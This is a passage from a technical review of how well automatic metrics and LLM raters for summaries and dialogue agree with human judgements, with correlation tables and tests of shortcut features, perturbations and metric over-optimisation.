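where L is the likelihood that DialoGPT would produce the reaction after the conversation. For consistency the list contains only complaints, such as "Stop contradicting yourself!", so the score is simply lower when a complaint is more likely. FED needs no training on rated dialogues, but it works only if people on Reddit tend to say such things after the faults in question.

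### UniEval on Topical-Chat

To adapt UniEval to dialogue, Zhong and colleagues kept the yes-or-no format and trained it on four of USR's qualities under new names. These are the pooled Spearman correlations with the Topical-Chat ratings:

| Metric | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.273 |
| METEOR | 0.191 | 0.302 | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.331 |
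| USR, best score for each quality | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| UniEval | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |

UniEval's average correlation with human judgements is 43% higher than USR's on dialogue, compared with a 23% gain over BARTScore on summaries. Its Pearson correlation is 0.595 for coherence, about two-thirds of the reliability ceiling, and 0.444 for naturalness, roughly half of it. The intermediate tasks also helped here, although they are unrelated to conversation, and the average fell to 0.513 without them.

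Zhong and colleagues also tested UniEval on a question that was not in its training data, whether a reply was understandable. Its scores had a correlation of 0.468 with the human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best USR score. This is good evidence that a new question can replace new training data, at least when the new quality is close to those the model was trained on.

The versions trained on a single quality show how close these qualities are:

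| Version trained on | Naturalness ratings | Coherence ratings | Engagingness ratings | Groundedness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

The naturalness version predicts how engaging a reply is almost as well as it predicts how natural the reply is. A likely reason is that the data mixes human and model replies, and the human ones got the highest marks on all the qualities. A metric that detects human-sounding text will therefore correlate with every quality. Groundedness, meaning whether the reply uses the supplied fact, is the most distinct quality, as consistency was for summaries.

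These results come from one dataset, in which one model generated all the machine replies. Zhong and colleagues did not test UniEval on PersonaChat or FED, so the evidence that it outperforms USR comes from only 300 replies.

### GPTScore and BARTScore on FED

For dialogue, GPTScore is based on the probability that a model answers "Yes" to a question about the conversation. Fu and colleagues tried five GPT-3 models on the FED ratings and calculated pooled Spearman correlations for each quality. The averages over all qualities were:

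| Metric | Whole conversations | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, news-tuned | −0.085 | 0.057 |
| BARTScore, news and paraphrases | −0.140 | 0.077 |
| FED | 0.204 | 0.119 |
| DynaEval | 0.398 | 0.256 |
| GPTScore, text-ada-001 | 0.253 | 0.161 |
| GPTScore, text-babbage-001 | 0.213 | 0.099 |
| GPTScore, text-curie-001 | 0.286 | 0.254 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | 0.543 | 0.383 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.135 | 0.328 |

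DynaEval is a trained evaluator that represents a conversation as a network of linked remarks and learns to tell real conversations from damaged ones.

The two largest GPT-3 models are the same size, but the newer one, text-davinci-003, had further training on human feedback. Fu and colleagues found the newer model better at evaluating summaries. On dialogue, its correlation with human ratings is lower than the older model's, by 0.408 for whole conversations and 0.055 for single replies. (The paper's text attaches these two gaps to the wrong sets of ratings, but its table is clear.) Across the ten qualities rated for whole conversations, the newer model's correlations range from −0.101 to 0.341 and the older model's from 0.329 to 0.669, so one or two odd questions cannot explain the gap. Fu and colleagues leave the cause open. Feedback training may have made the model more likely to answer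 "Yes" regardless of the conversation, but they did not test this.

Some of the questions also match the ratings poorly. People rated one reply at a time, but the questions in the prompt are about "the responses of AI" in general. The question for specificity is whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation", which has no sensible yes-or-no answer.

Changing the question could raise the correlation as much as changing the model. With text-curie-001, asking only whether a response was interesting gave a correlation of 0.308 with ratings of interest. Asking whether it was interesting, specific and engaging gave 0.486, and adding more qualities gave 0.514, slightly higher than the much larger text-davinci-001 achieved with the simple question. If a question about interest works better when it also asks about correctness and relevance, either the raters counted those qualities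 as part of interest or the model responded to general praise. The score is not a clean measure of interest in either case.

The version of BARTScore tuned on news correlates positively with human ratings of summaries but slightly negatively with human ratings of whole conversations, so a metric that works on one task may not work on another. Metrics based on word probability may also favour dull replies, because stock phrases are easy to predict, but the evidence is mixed. USR's word-probability sub-metric correlates at −0.10 with ratings of interest on PersonaChat and at 0.33 on Topical-Chat.

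Even the best figures are imprecise because they come from only 124 conversations. A correlation of 0.54 for one quality has a rough 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.65. The gap between the two largest GPT-3 models is too wide to be due to chance, but the order of the three smaller ones, and their lead over the FED metric, could easily change with other conversations.

### The same metrics on ten datasets

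Developers usually test a dialogue metric on ratings they collected themselves. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten sets of ratings, which made it possible to see how each one did away from home. These are pooled Spearman correlations with overall quality for five of the metrics on six of the datasets:

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter | FED, single replies |
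|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.500 | 0.057 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| GRADE | 0.217 | 0.352 | 0.571 | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| DEB | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| DynaEval | −0.022 | 0.171 | 0.131 | 0.120 | 0.246 | 0.323 |
| METEOR | 0.391 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.323 | none |

GRADE follows how topics change from one remark to the next, and the ConvAI2 and DailyDialog ratings in the table come from the GRADE paper. DEB is a language model trained on Reddit and then on replies that people wrote either to be relevant or to seem relevant when they were not. ConvAI2 is a variant of PersonaChat, and DailyDialog consists of written conversations about everyday life.

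No metric does well on every dataset. USR and GRADE do best on the data their developers used or on similar data, and DynaEval, the weakest on Topical-Chat, is the strongest on FED. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the training conversations, design choices and tuning all tend to fit a metric to its developers' dataset. The correlation reported in the paper that introduced a metric is therefore likely to be higher than the metric's correlation on other conversations.

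A metric's results also depend on the quality of the chatbots it scores. Topical-Chat, PersonaChat and the Twitter set contain replies from fairly simple systems, and METEOR does surprisingly well on them because a bad reply from a weak system often has no relevant words. It does much worse on the ConvAI2 and DailyDialog ratings, which include stronger systems. Many of the metrics that use BERT or similar models also lose accuracy as the conversation gets longer. A FED reply comes after an average of 87 words of conversation, and a ConvAI2 reply after 23.

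USR's correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog depends heavily on which set of ratings is used. It is 0.057 on the ratings in the table, but 0.640 and 0.645 on two other sets of ratings for replies to DailyDialog conversations. One of those sets mixes human replies with the output of a simple neural system, which makes the comparisons easy. The other contains only replies from a simple system, and its raters judged coherence instead of overall quality.

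Coherence may be the clearest case in dialogue of one name being used for two different qualities. USR and GRADE correlate strongly with the coherence ratings in the set just described, at 0.645 and 0.697, but poorly with coherence in the FED ratings of whole conversations. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two groups of raters were judging different things, but they could not check because the developers of the first set did not publish exact instructions.

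Metrics built to score single replies were even worse at predicting FED's ratings of whole conversations. DynaEval's correlation with the overall rating was 0.547, the FED metric's was 0.320 and USR's was 0.062. On DSTC9, a collection of 2,200 conversations between people and 20 modern chatbots, the best correlation for individual conversations was only 0.140, from FlowScore, whose system-level correlation was 0.900. FlowScore could help a developer choose between chatbots, but it would be almost useless for finding the conversations that went badly.

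System-level correlations can also be uninformative. Two of the ten datasets contain only two systems, and a correlation over two points is always 1 or −1. In the table, several metrics therefore score 1 on DailyDialog and several others score −1, but each score shows only whether the metric ordered one pair of systems correctly.

Combining metrics gave more consistent results. A simple average of all the metrics reached 0.473 on Topical-Chat, 0.534 on PersonaChat and 0.561 on ConvAI2, higher than USR on all three. On DailyDialog it reached only 0.149, so averaging does not give a good result when most of the metrics perform poorly on the same dataset.

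### A more repeatable human evaluation

In most of these datasets, raters read a conversation they had not taken part in. Ji and colleagues instead had crowdworkers type at least ten remarks to a chatbot on a subject of their choice, then rate it from 0 to 100 on seven statements, including that it was consistent, fluent, repetitive or on topic. They tested five models, each with and without an assigned character, making ten chatbots in all.

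To catch careless workers, Ji and colleagues added an eleventh chatbot that gave random replies with some of the words scrambled. They discarded anyone whose ratings did not put this chatbot significantly below the others, which removed about 30% of the 249 workers in the first run and 44% of 248 in the second. They also adjusted for workers who rated harshly or generously. Each run cost less than $250.

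The Pearson correlation between the two runs was 0.969 for the chatbots' overall scores, 0.960 for fluency and 0.899 for consistency. Each score averages about 70 to 115 conversations, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement between USR's raters. When two workers passed the check and rated the same set of chatbots, their ratings typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, not far above those of USR's raters. The method is repeatable because of the filtering, the adjustment and above all the number of ratings. Developers need a repeatable average to compare systems, but it does not make a rating of one conversation more reliable.

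Ji and colleagues then compared metrics with the first run's scores. The correlations are at system level, so each rests on ten points:

| Quality | FED metric | USR | USR, fact sub-metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.590 | −0.230 | 0.205 |
| Consistent | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.652 |
| Fluent | −0.138 | −0.227 | 0.151 |
| Stays on topic | 0.046 | 0.222 | 0.746 |
| Not repetitive | 0.841 | −0.713 | −0.568 |

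Ten data points support few conclusions. The 95% interval around FED's correlation of 0.590 runs from about −0.06 to 0.89, so FED may be unrelated to overall quality. Neither FED nor USR shows any sign of measuring fluency. The results for repetition are firmer. FED gives higher scores to chatbots that repeat themselves less, while USR gives them lower scores.

USR's poor result is hard to explain. Mehri and Eskenazi warned that it might not suit systems that pick a ready-made reply instead of writing one, and the two models that people rated highest here do this. But Yeh and colleagues found that USR did better on such systems (0.415) than on those that write their own replies (0.149). The change from single replies to whole conversations may matter more, since USR was trained to recognise a plausible next reply, and a chatbot can produce ten plausible replies that all say much the same.

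Reference-based metrics did far worse. BLEU's correlation with the overall ratings was −0.883 and ROUGE-L's was −0.799, so both ranked the chatbots in nearly the reverse of the order people did. Ji and colleagues calculated these scores on a standard test set, not on the conversations people rated, but developers also use a standard test set when they compare chatbots with BLEU.

### Conversations between two LLMs

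Some recent studies use an LLM to rate conversations in which LLMs play both speakers. For *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 counselling conversations, with one model instance as the therapist and another as the client. Two experts in clinical psychology rated 120 of them on six qualities, including coherence, empathy and adherence to the counselling method, using the same five-point scales as the LLM rater.

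The experts' agreement over all six qualities was 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It was highest for adherence, at 0.79. Meng and colleagues define coherence as the logical flow of the whole dialogue, which gives raters less to check than a list of approved counselling techniques does. When two experts disagree this much, an LLM rater could judge the dialogues well and still correlate only moderately with them.

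The sample is also small for evaluating an LLM rater on each quality separately. With 120 conversations, a correlation below about 0.18 cannot be distinguished from zero, and with only the 20 conversations from each of the six models, the threshold rises to about 0.44. An LLM rater could therefore look useless on one model's conversations and quite good on another's by chance. If the models' conversations are nearly all coherent, the narrow range of quality would lower the correlation further.

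## Controlled tests of what the scores respond to

A metric can correlate well with human ratings without measuring the quality that people rated. On Topical-Chat, for example, a metric could do well merely by recognising human writing. Such a metric relies on a shortcut, a surface feature that it scores instead of the quality.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give a more extreme example. If a set of test replies contained only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker would rank the replies almost perfectly, although it could not tell a relevant reply from a well-written irrelevant one. The paper calls a feature like grammaticality a "spurious correlate" when it tracks human ratings in the data used for validation but not in data where the feature and quality vary separately.

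Experiments can test whether a metric's scores respond to the quality it is meant to measure or to a shortcut. Researchers can compare texts that barely differ in the suspected shortcut, or deliberately damage one quality of a text and check which scores fall.

### Copied wording and factual consistency

A summary that copies whole sentences from an article rarely gets the facts wrong, so a metric could use copying as a shortcut for judging consistency. *Coverage* is the share of a summary's words that come from the article. *Density* is the average length of the copied stretch that each word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. A ten-word summary with copied stretches of six and three words and one new word has a coverage of 0.9 and a density of (6 × 6 + 3 × 3) / 10, or 4.5. If all nine copied words formed one stretch, coverage would still be 0.9, but density would be 8.1.

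Density and coverage don't check facts. Yet Fabbri and colleagues found a system-level τ of 0.647 between density and the experts' consistency ratings, which means density ranked about 82% of system pairs in the same order as the experts. Only ROUGE-3 (0.706) and one version of BERTScore (0.662) did better. Three reference-free metrics that use neural networks, SummaQA, SUPERT and BLANC, reached 0.603, 0.588 and 0.559. Coverage reached only 0.353. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that density does well because most of the systems they tested write few sentences of their own.

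Durmus and colleagues examined two fact-checking metrics, FactCC and DAE. FactCC's developers trained it on article sentences they had altered automatically, much as Zhong and colleagues did for UniEval's consistency score. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. Across individual SummEval summaries, FactCC's Spearman correlation was 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE's was 0.38 and 0.76. Density's own correlation with the ratings matched DAE's and exceeded FactCC's.

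A higher correlation with density than with people is not damning in itself, because density has an exact value and human ratings contain errors and ties. It is more useful to ask how much of the agreement with people remains when density is held constant. The *partial correlation* estimates this:

r = (r_MH − r_MD × r_DH) / √[(1 − r_MD²)(1 − r_DH²)]

Here M is the metric, H is the human ratings and D is density. If density's correlation with the ratings is about 0.38, like DAE's, the partial correlation is roughly 0.15 for DAE and 0.18 for FactCC. Both metrics detect a little that copying does not explain.

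The shortcut matters most when a developer compares good systems that write their own sentences. Durmus and colleagues took the 16 SummEval systems and counted how often each metric ranked a pair differently from the experts. They then repeated the count for systems with an average consistency above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. These are the error rates:

| Metric | All pairs | Consistent systems that copy less |
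|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 43% | 73% |
| Density | 19% | 60% |
| FactCC | 21% | 62% |
| DAE | 20% | 62% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer model | 22% | 72% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 15% | 41% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so all but the last of these metrics did worse than chance on the second group. Some of the errors may come from the human ratings. Five of the abstractive systems that pass the consistency cut average between 4.90 and 4.96, which is too close to rank them from 100 articles. Random error in the ratings would push the error rate towards 50%, not above it, but with so few systems the exact percentages are uncertain.

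Durmus and colleagues designed the metric in the last row to depend less on density. They trained the Electra model on FactCC's altered sentences and added a second component that predicts density from the model's internal representation of the text. Training adjusts the rest of the model to make that prediction worse, so the model has to judge consistency from features that carry little information about copying. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28. The rebuilt FactCC in the row above uses the same model and data without the second component, so the improvement comes from that component and not from Electra.

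An error rate of 41% is still poor, equivalent to a τ of about 0.18. Density does provide some useful information, because copying protects a summary from factual errors, and a metric that uses density will often be right about older systems. Such a metric fails when all the candidates copy about equally little.

Durmus and colleagues did not test BARTScore, GPTScore or UniEval. Copying probably affects the two likelihood metrics, since a model given the article can easily predict a sentence copied from it, and BARTScore is known to rank extractive systems less accurately than abstractive ones. UniEval's training resembles FactCC's, which is a reason to suspect that copying affects it too. But UniEval also did fairly well on the XSUM factuality ratings, and a metric that mainly detected copying would be unlikely to do so because XSUM's one-sentence summaries mostly rephrase the article.

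### Length, perplexity and repetition

For dialogue, Durmus and colleagues tested three metrics that score the overall quality of a reply. DialogRPT predicts how Reddit users would react to it, MAUDE learned to tell real replies from corrupted ones, and USL-H scores three aspects and combines them. The suspected shortcuts were the reply's length and its perplexity under GPT-2. Neither takes the conversation into account. The table gives Spearman correlations for two of the metrics:

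| Metric and dataset | Human ratings | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H, PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.092 | 0.506 |
| USL-H, Topical-Chat | 0.318 | 0.037 | 0.359 |
| USL-H, DailyDialog | 0.094 | 0.048 | −0.208 |
| MAUDE, PersonaChat | 0.303 | 0.373 | −0.089 |
| MAUDE, Topical-Chat | 0.135 | 0.243 | −0.191 |
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | −0.074 | −0.076 | 0.102 |

On Topical-Chat, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human judgements better than any of the three metrics. On PersonaChat, USL-H did best and the combination came close. These results are a strong reason for caution about the datasets, where long replies tend to be good, but weaker evidence about how the metrics work. USL-H scores longer replies higher on two datasets and shorter replies higher on the third, which a metric that simply rewarded length would not do.

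The evidence is clearer for groundedness, which is whether a reply agrees with a supplied Wikipedia passage. MNLI+Adv, a metric built for this task, correlated more strongly with density (0.514) than with human judgements (0.373). Density and coverage each correlated better with human judgements than MNLI+Adv did.

Perplexity is also flawed as a measure of fluency because it varies with passage length. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to calculate it for 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. All the passages are good prose, so a sound measure should give them similar values. But most passages shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and the values fell as the passages got longer.

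Scored separately, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 (17 tokens) and 187.9 (10 tokens). If the sentences did not affect each other, the joined text would have a perplexity of about 107. Its actual perplexity is 60.6, because the first sentence makes the second easier for the model to predict.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the ends of the passages, a common fault in machine-written text. Perplexity should rise, since lower values are supposed to mean better writing:

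| Repeated text | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | none |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, three times | 88 | 25% |
| Last five tokens, three times | 22 | 0.9% |
| Last ten tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A single repeated token raised the perplexity of most passages, but the average fell because perplexity dropped sharply in a few passages where it had been enormous. Once a loop has started, the model assigns each further repetition a high probability, which improves the score. Deleting only the last punctuation mark of each passage raised average perplexity from 169 to 280.

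BARTScore and GPTScore are probably less sensitive to length, because the article gives the model some context for the summary's opening words. It does not fix the problem of repetition. After "caught on camera camera", another "camera" is easy to predict, even though SummEval's experts gave that summary 1.7 for fluency. Wang and colleagues recommend lowering a text's score for repeated word sequences and using several measures together, but they do not offer a replacement. They also found perplexity fairly stable above 100 tokens, so comparing long texts is safer than comparing short ones.

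### Metrics as text generators

The criticisms so far concern particular shortcuts. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a general argument against using any reference-free metric to measure progress:

1. A system that generates text gives a score to each possible output y for an input x, then searches for the output with the highest score.
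2. A reference-free metric also gives a score to each y for an x.
3. The metric can therefore act as a generator, and some search procedure will find the output it scores highest.

If so, the system that scores best on the metric is the metric's own model with a good search procedure, and systems that write like this model will also score well. A text that is better than the metric's highest-scoring output, such as a skilled human translation, may score lower because it is different. Reference-based metrics avoid this problem because they also use a human text that the system does not have when it writes.

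Deutsch and colleagues generated text to score highly on each of three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log probability given the source, as BARTScore does for summaries, so they used Prism-src's own model to produce the translations. For COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, they had a translation system produce several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, a question-answering metric for summaries, they built each summary from the article's sentences, each time adding the one that raised the score most.

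All three searches scored higher than every system in the test collections, often by a wide margin. On German-to-English translation, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. The quality of the outputs did not match their scores. One German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover, and the word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which he has "one powerful cat" and a lower score, −1.6, to the correct human translation. The summaries that maximised QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores on REALSumm.

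Deutsch and colleagues also tested whether each metric in effect measures similarity to the output it scores highest. They used those outputs as reference texts, scored the other systems against them with a reference-based metric, and compared the results with the metric's original scores. The system-level Pearson correlation averaged 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval.

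The evidence that reference-free metrics score human writing too low is uneven. Only one German-to-English system scored below the human translation on Prism-src, which is strong evidence of bias. Nearly all the summarizers scored above the reference summaries on QuestEval, but those scores may be correct, since SummEval's experts also rated many systems above the references. COMET-QE was less biased against human text, probably because its training data included human ratings of human translations.

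Deutsch and colleagues judged the quality of the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics rather than human raters, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found that Prism-src did not rank systems too highly when their output resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did not visibly harm the rankings in that study.

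### How far the argument applies to UniEval and LLM raters

The logical part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to human raters. A person who marks a summary after reading the article assigns a score to y given x, and some summary would get that person's highest mark, but this doesn't make human ratings useless. The harm comes from a scorer's errors, which a search for high-scoring summaries will find and exploit, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence about those errors.

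That evidence is fairly strong for UniEval. The argument doesn't cover its relevance score, which needs a reference summary, but it does cover the other three. The fluency score is computed from one sentence at a time, so a well-written sentence about an unrelated subject could get full marks. The earlier experiments that trained summarisers on UniEval's scores also fit the argument, as does its apparent tendency to give higher scores to summaries in the style of its news training data.

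The argument applies less clearly to LLM raters. A rater that answers from 1 to 5 gives its top mark to many texts, so it has no single highest-scoring output, and it was not built from the benchmark's summaries. But the same model could write summaries itself, and GPT-4 rates GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones, as the argument predicts. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* also cites earlier studies that found LLM raters prefer longer answers. A developer who uses an LLM rater to pick the best of ten drafts should therefore measure the improvement some other way.

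Deutsch and colleagues do not want to abandon reference-free metrics. They accept that a reference text adds little when judging fluency or consistency with the source, and they offer no unbiased alternative. They advise reporting such scores as descriptions of a system's behaviour and not treating a higher score as the goal.

Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, give a different reply. Their reference-free metric for relevance checks whether a summary contains the article's most distinctive words. They concede that extracting text that contains those words would easily earn a high score, but argue that the extracted text would do badly on measures of other qualities, such as fluency. This argument holds better for coherence than for fluency. SummEval's four systems that extract whole sentences all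 average at least 4.8 for fluency, while three of them average between 3.2 and 3.7 for coherence. Using several metrics also helps only until someone optimises all of them at once, as Ryu and colleagues did with UniEval's four scores.

### Damaging one quality at a time

A more direct test is to change a text and see how its scores change. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for making such changes, covering 18 qualities across six tasks, including summaries, dialogue and translation. One template swaps names, turning "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic", which should lower a score for correctness. Others reorder the sentences of a summary, replace nouns with unclear pronouns, or make a chatbot repeat itself. Some templates make changes that should not affect the scores,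 such as writing "tasty" for "delicious" or "two hours" for "2 hours".

People also rated the altered texts, so Sai and colleagues could compare the change in a metric's score with the change in human scores. When they tested existing metrics with the templates, these changes disagreed for several kinds of damage. Most of these metrics, like BARTScore, gave only one overall score. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that the templates can also help a developer choose a metric that is strong on one particular property.

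LLM raters give separate scores for each quality of a text, so Hu and colleagues could test whether damaging a text lowers the scores for the qualities affected. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables), then damage each one in 18 ways. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each kind of damage should affect. When the annotators were given detailed definitions of the qualities, their judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

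GPT-3.5 then rated every text before and after the damage. The table shows how far three of its scores fell on average. The consistency column is the score that Hu and colleagues call faithfulness:

| Damage | Should lower | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | fluency | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| Unnatural word order | fluency | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Repeated content | fluency | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
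| Sentences in the wrong order | coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wrong linking words | coherence | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Unsupported additions | consistency | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Facts that contradict the source | consistency | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 |

The coherence score barely responds to incoherent sentence order. In one example, a summary about a man choosing a tablet starts with "Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it", before the reader knows what "it" is. Changes of this kind lowered the coherence score by 0.15 on average, while contradicting the source lowered it by 2.91, about 19 times as much. Yet the same model, with the same style of prompt, had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with the experts' coherence ratings on SummEval. A metric can therefore correlate fairly well with human coherence ratings while barely responding to the order of sentences.

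Other results were better. Unsupported additions lowered the consistency score far more than the other two scores, and spelling mistakes affected fluency most. The texts are also short, and a three-sentence summary may still be easy to follow after its sentences are reordered, although the annotators thought the reordering should count against it. The definition of fluency required raters to penalise repetition, but the human annotators overlooked it as well.

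GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right score but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, an open model tuned for grading, was the worst at both.

Hu and colleagues tried several remedies, none of which helped much:

- longer and more precise definitions of the quality;
- an explicit instruction to consider only that quality;
- a request to list the relevant faults before giving a score;
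- a second step in which the model checked whether its rating had followed the definition;
- definitions of the other qualities, for contrast.

The scores for different qualities moved together even when the prompt contained no definition, so the models' judgements seem to be sensitive to grammar and contradictions by default. More detailed definitions made the scores somewhat less alike.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) perturbed the prompt instead of the text being rated. They left the SummEval summaries unchanged and added a false human rating to the prompt. If most experts had given a summary a high mark, they told Google's Gemini 1 that a human expert had given it the lowest mark, and if most had given it a low mark, they said the expert had given it the highest. Krippendorff's α between Gemini's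 ratings and the experts' fell from 0.29 to −0.49 for coherence and from 0.37 to −0.56 for relevance. Only 5% of the coherence ratings stayed the same.

This experiment shows how strongly an earlier rating in the prompt pulls the model's score towards it. It does not show whether a fluency score responds to fluency, because the fluency of the texts never changed. The second round of SummEval's expert ratings suggests that earlier ratings influence people too. For LLM raters, leaving earlier ratings of a text out of the prompt avoids the problem.

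### Scores that depend on the other qualities

Damaging a text in exactly one respect is difficult, and for some qualities, such as a summary's relevance, it is hard to see how to start. In August 2026, Li and Chaturvedi published a test that uses existing human ratings instead. It relies on texts that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as the "camera camera camera" summary, which is consistent but not fluent. If poor fluency lowers a metric's consistency score, the metric will misjudge this summary but correctly judge one that is good in every respect.

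To measure this for consistency, for example, they convert the human scores for each quality to percentiles and calculate how far each summary's consistency percentile lies from the average of its other percentiles. Among summaries with the same consistency score, the half with the larger differences goes into an "uneven" group and the rest into an "even" group. The result, called CorrGap, is the difference in the rater's correlation with people between the two groups:

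CorrGap = |τ(even) − τ(uneven)|

Splitting the summaries within each score keeps the spread of human scores similar in both groups, so a gap does not arise just because one group is easier to rank. A rater that judges each quality separately should have a gap near 0.

Li and Chaturvedi checked the measure on FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and counts how many the source supports, so fluency and coherence should have little effect on the score. FactScore's gap for consistency was 0.05 to 0.06 with three models and was never statistically significant. When the same models analysed a summary and then rated it, the gap was 0.12 to 0.22 and always significant.

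They then tested ten models with up to three prompting methods. Every combination had a significant gap for at least one quality, and on SummEval most had one for all four. The average gaps for three large open models that wrote an analysis first were:

| SummEval quality | Gap | Topical-Chat quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.318 | Coherence | 0.139 |
| Fluency | 0.342 | Naturalness | 0.144 |
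| Consistency | 0.205 | Groundedness | 0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.224 | Engagingness | 0.015 |

Among the models that wrote an analysis first, GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate on SummEval and had the smallest gap there, 0.203. Bigger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was almost as accurate but had the largest gap, 0.300, a difference that correlation alone would not show.

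Part of the gap may come from errors in the human ratings. An expert's mistaken coherence score will often differ from the summary's other scores, so mistakes will tend to collect in the uneven group and lower any rater's correlation there. Li and Chaturvedi found similar agreement between annotators in the two groups, which counts against this explanation. But on SummEval, the experts' second round may have left shared mistakes that this comparison cannot detect. The FactScore result is better evidence, though it covers only consistency. The test did not include UniEval, but UniEval's own cross-quality results suggest that its relevance score would have a similar problem.

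The written analyses show how the qualities get mixed up. In one, Llama 3.3 was rating the relevance of a summary about a football coach and complained that it "lacks a clear narrative flow", which is a matter of coherence. Li and Chaturvedi's remedy, DimCheck, has the model go through its analysis once for each of the other qualities, delete remarks that concern only that quality, and then give a new score. Here are the average results on SummEval:

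| Model | τ before | τ after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.300 | 0.279 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.263 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.418 | 0.420 | 0.253 | 0.239 |

The gaps shrank a little, but every model still had significant gaps for all four qualities. DimCheck edited between 46% and 84% of the analyses but changed only 9% to 14% of the scores, so most of the dependence seems to lie in the rating itself and not in the stray remarks. Telling the models to ignore the other qualities brought no consistent improvement, as in Hu and colleagues' tests. DimCheck is also slow. With Llama 3.3, it took about two hours to edit the SummEval analyses, compared with 20 minutes for the original ratings, although a smaller model trained on the edits cut the editing time to about 20 minutes.

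## Independent tests on newer text, other subjects and other languages

Most of the correlations so far come from SummEval, and many were reported by the metric's own developers. Of six further studies from 2025 and 2026, one re-ran published metrics on SummEval. The others covered summaries written by LLMs, documents other than news, languages other than English, and what the scores mean. Two of the six tested BARTScore, one tested UniEval, and none tested GPTScore.

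### Re-running the published figures

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, re-ran six metrics on SummEval, including BARTScore, UniEval and G-Eval. They used public copies of the models on their own machine, and replaced G-Eval's GPT-4 with two open models, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). These are their Spearman correlations beside the ones in the original papers:

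| Metric | Coherence, published | Coherence, re-run | Consistency, published | Consistency, re-run | Fluency, published | Fluency, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.45 | 0.382 | 0.24 | 0.356 | 0.22 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.53 | 0.446 | 0.43 | 0.449 | 0.34 |
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 | 0.582 | 0.55 | 0.507 | 0.62 | 0.506 | −0.01 |
| G-Eval, Qwen 2.5 | 0.582 | 0.38 | 0.507 | 0.47 | 0.506 | −0.07 |

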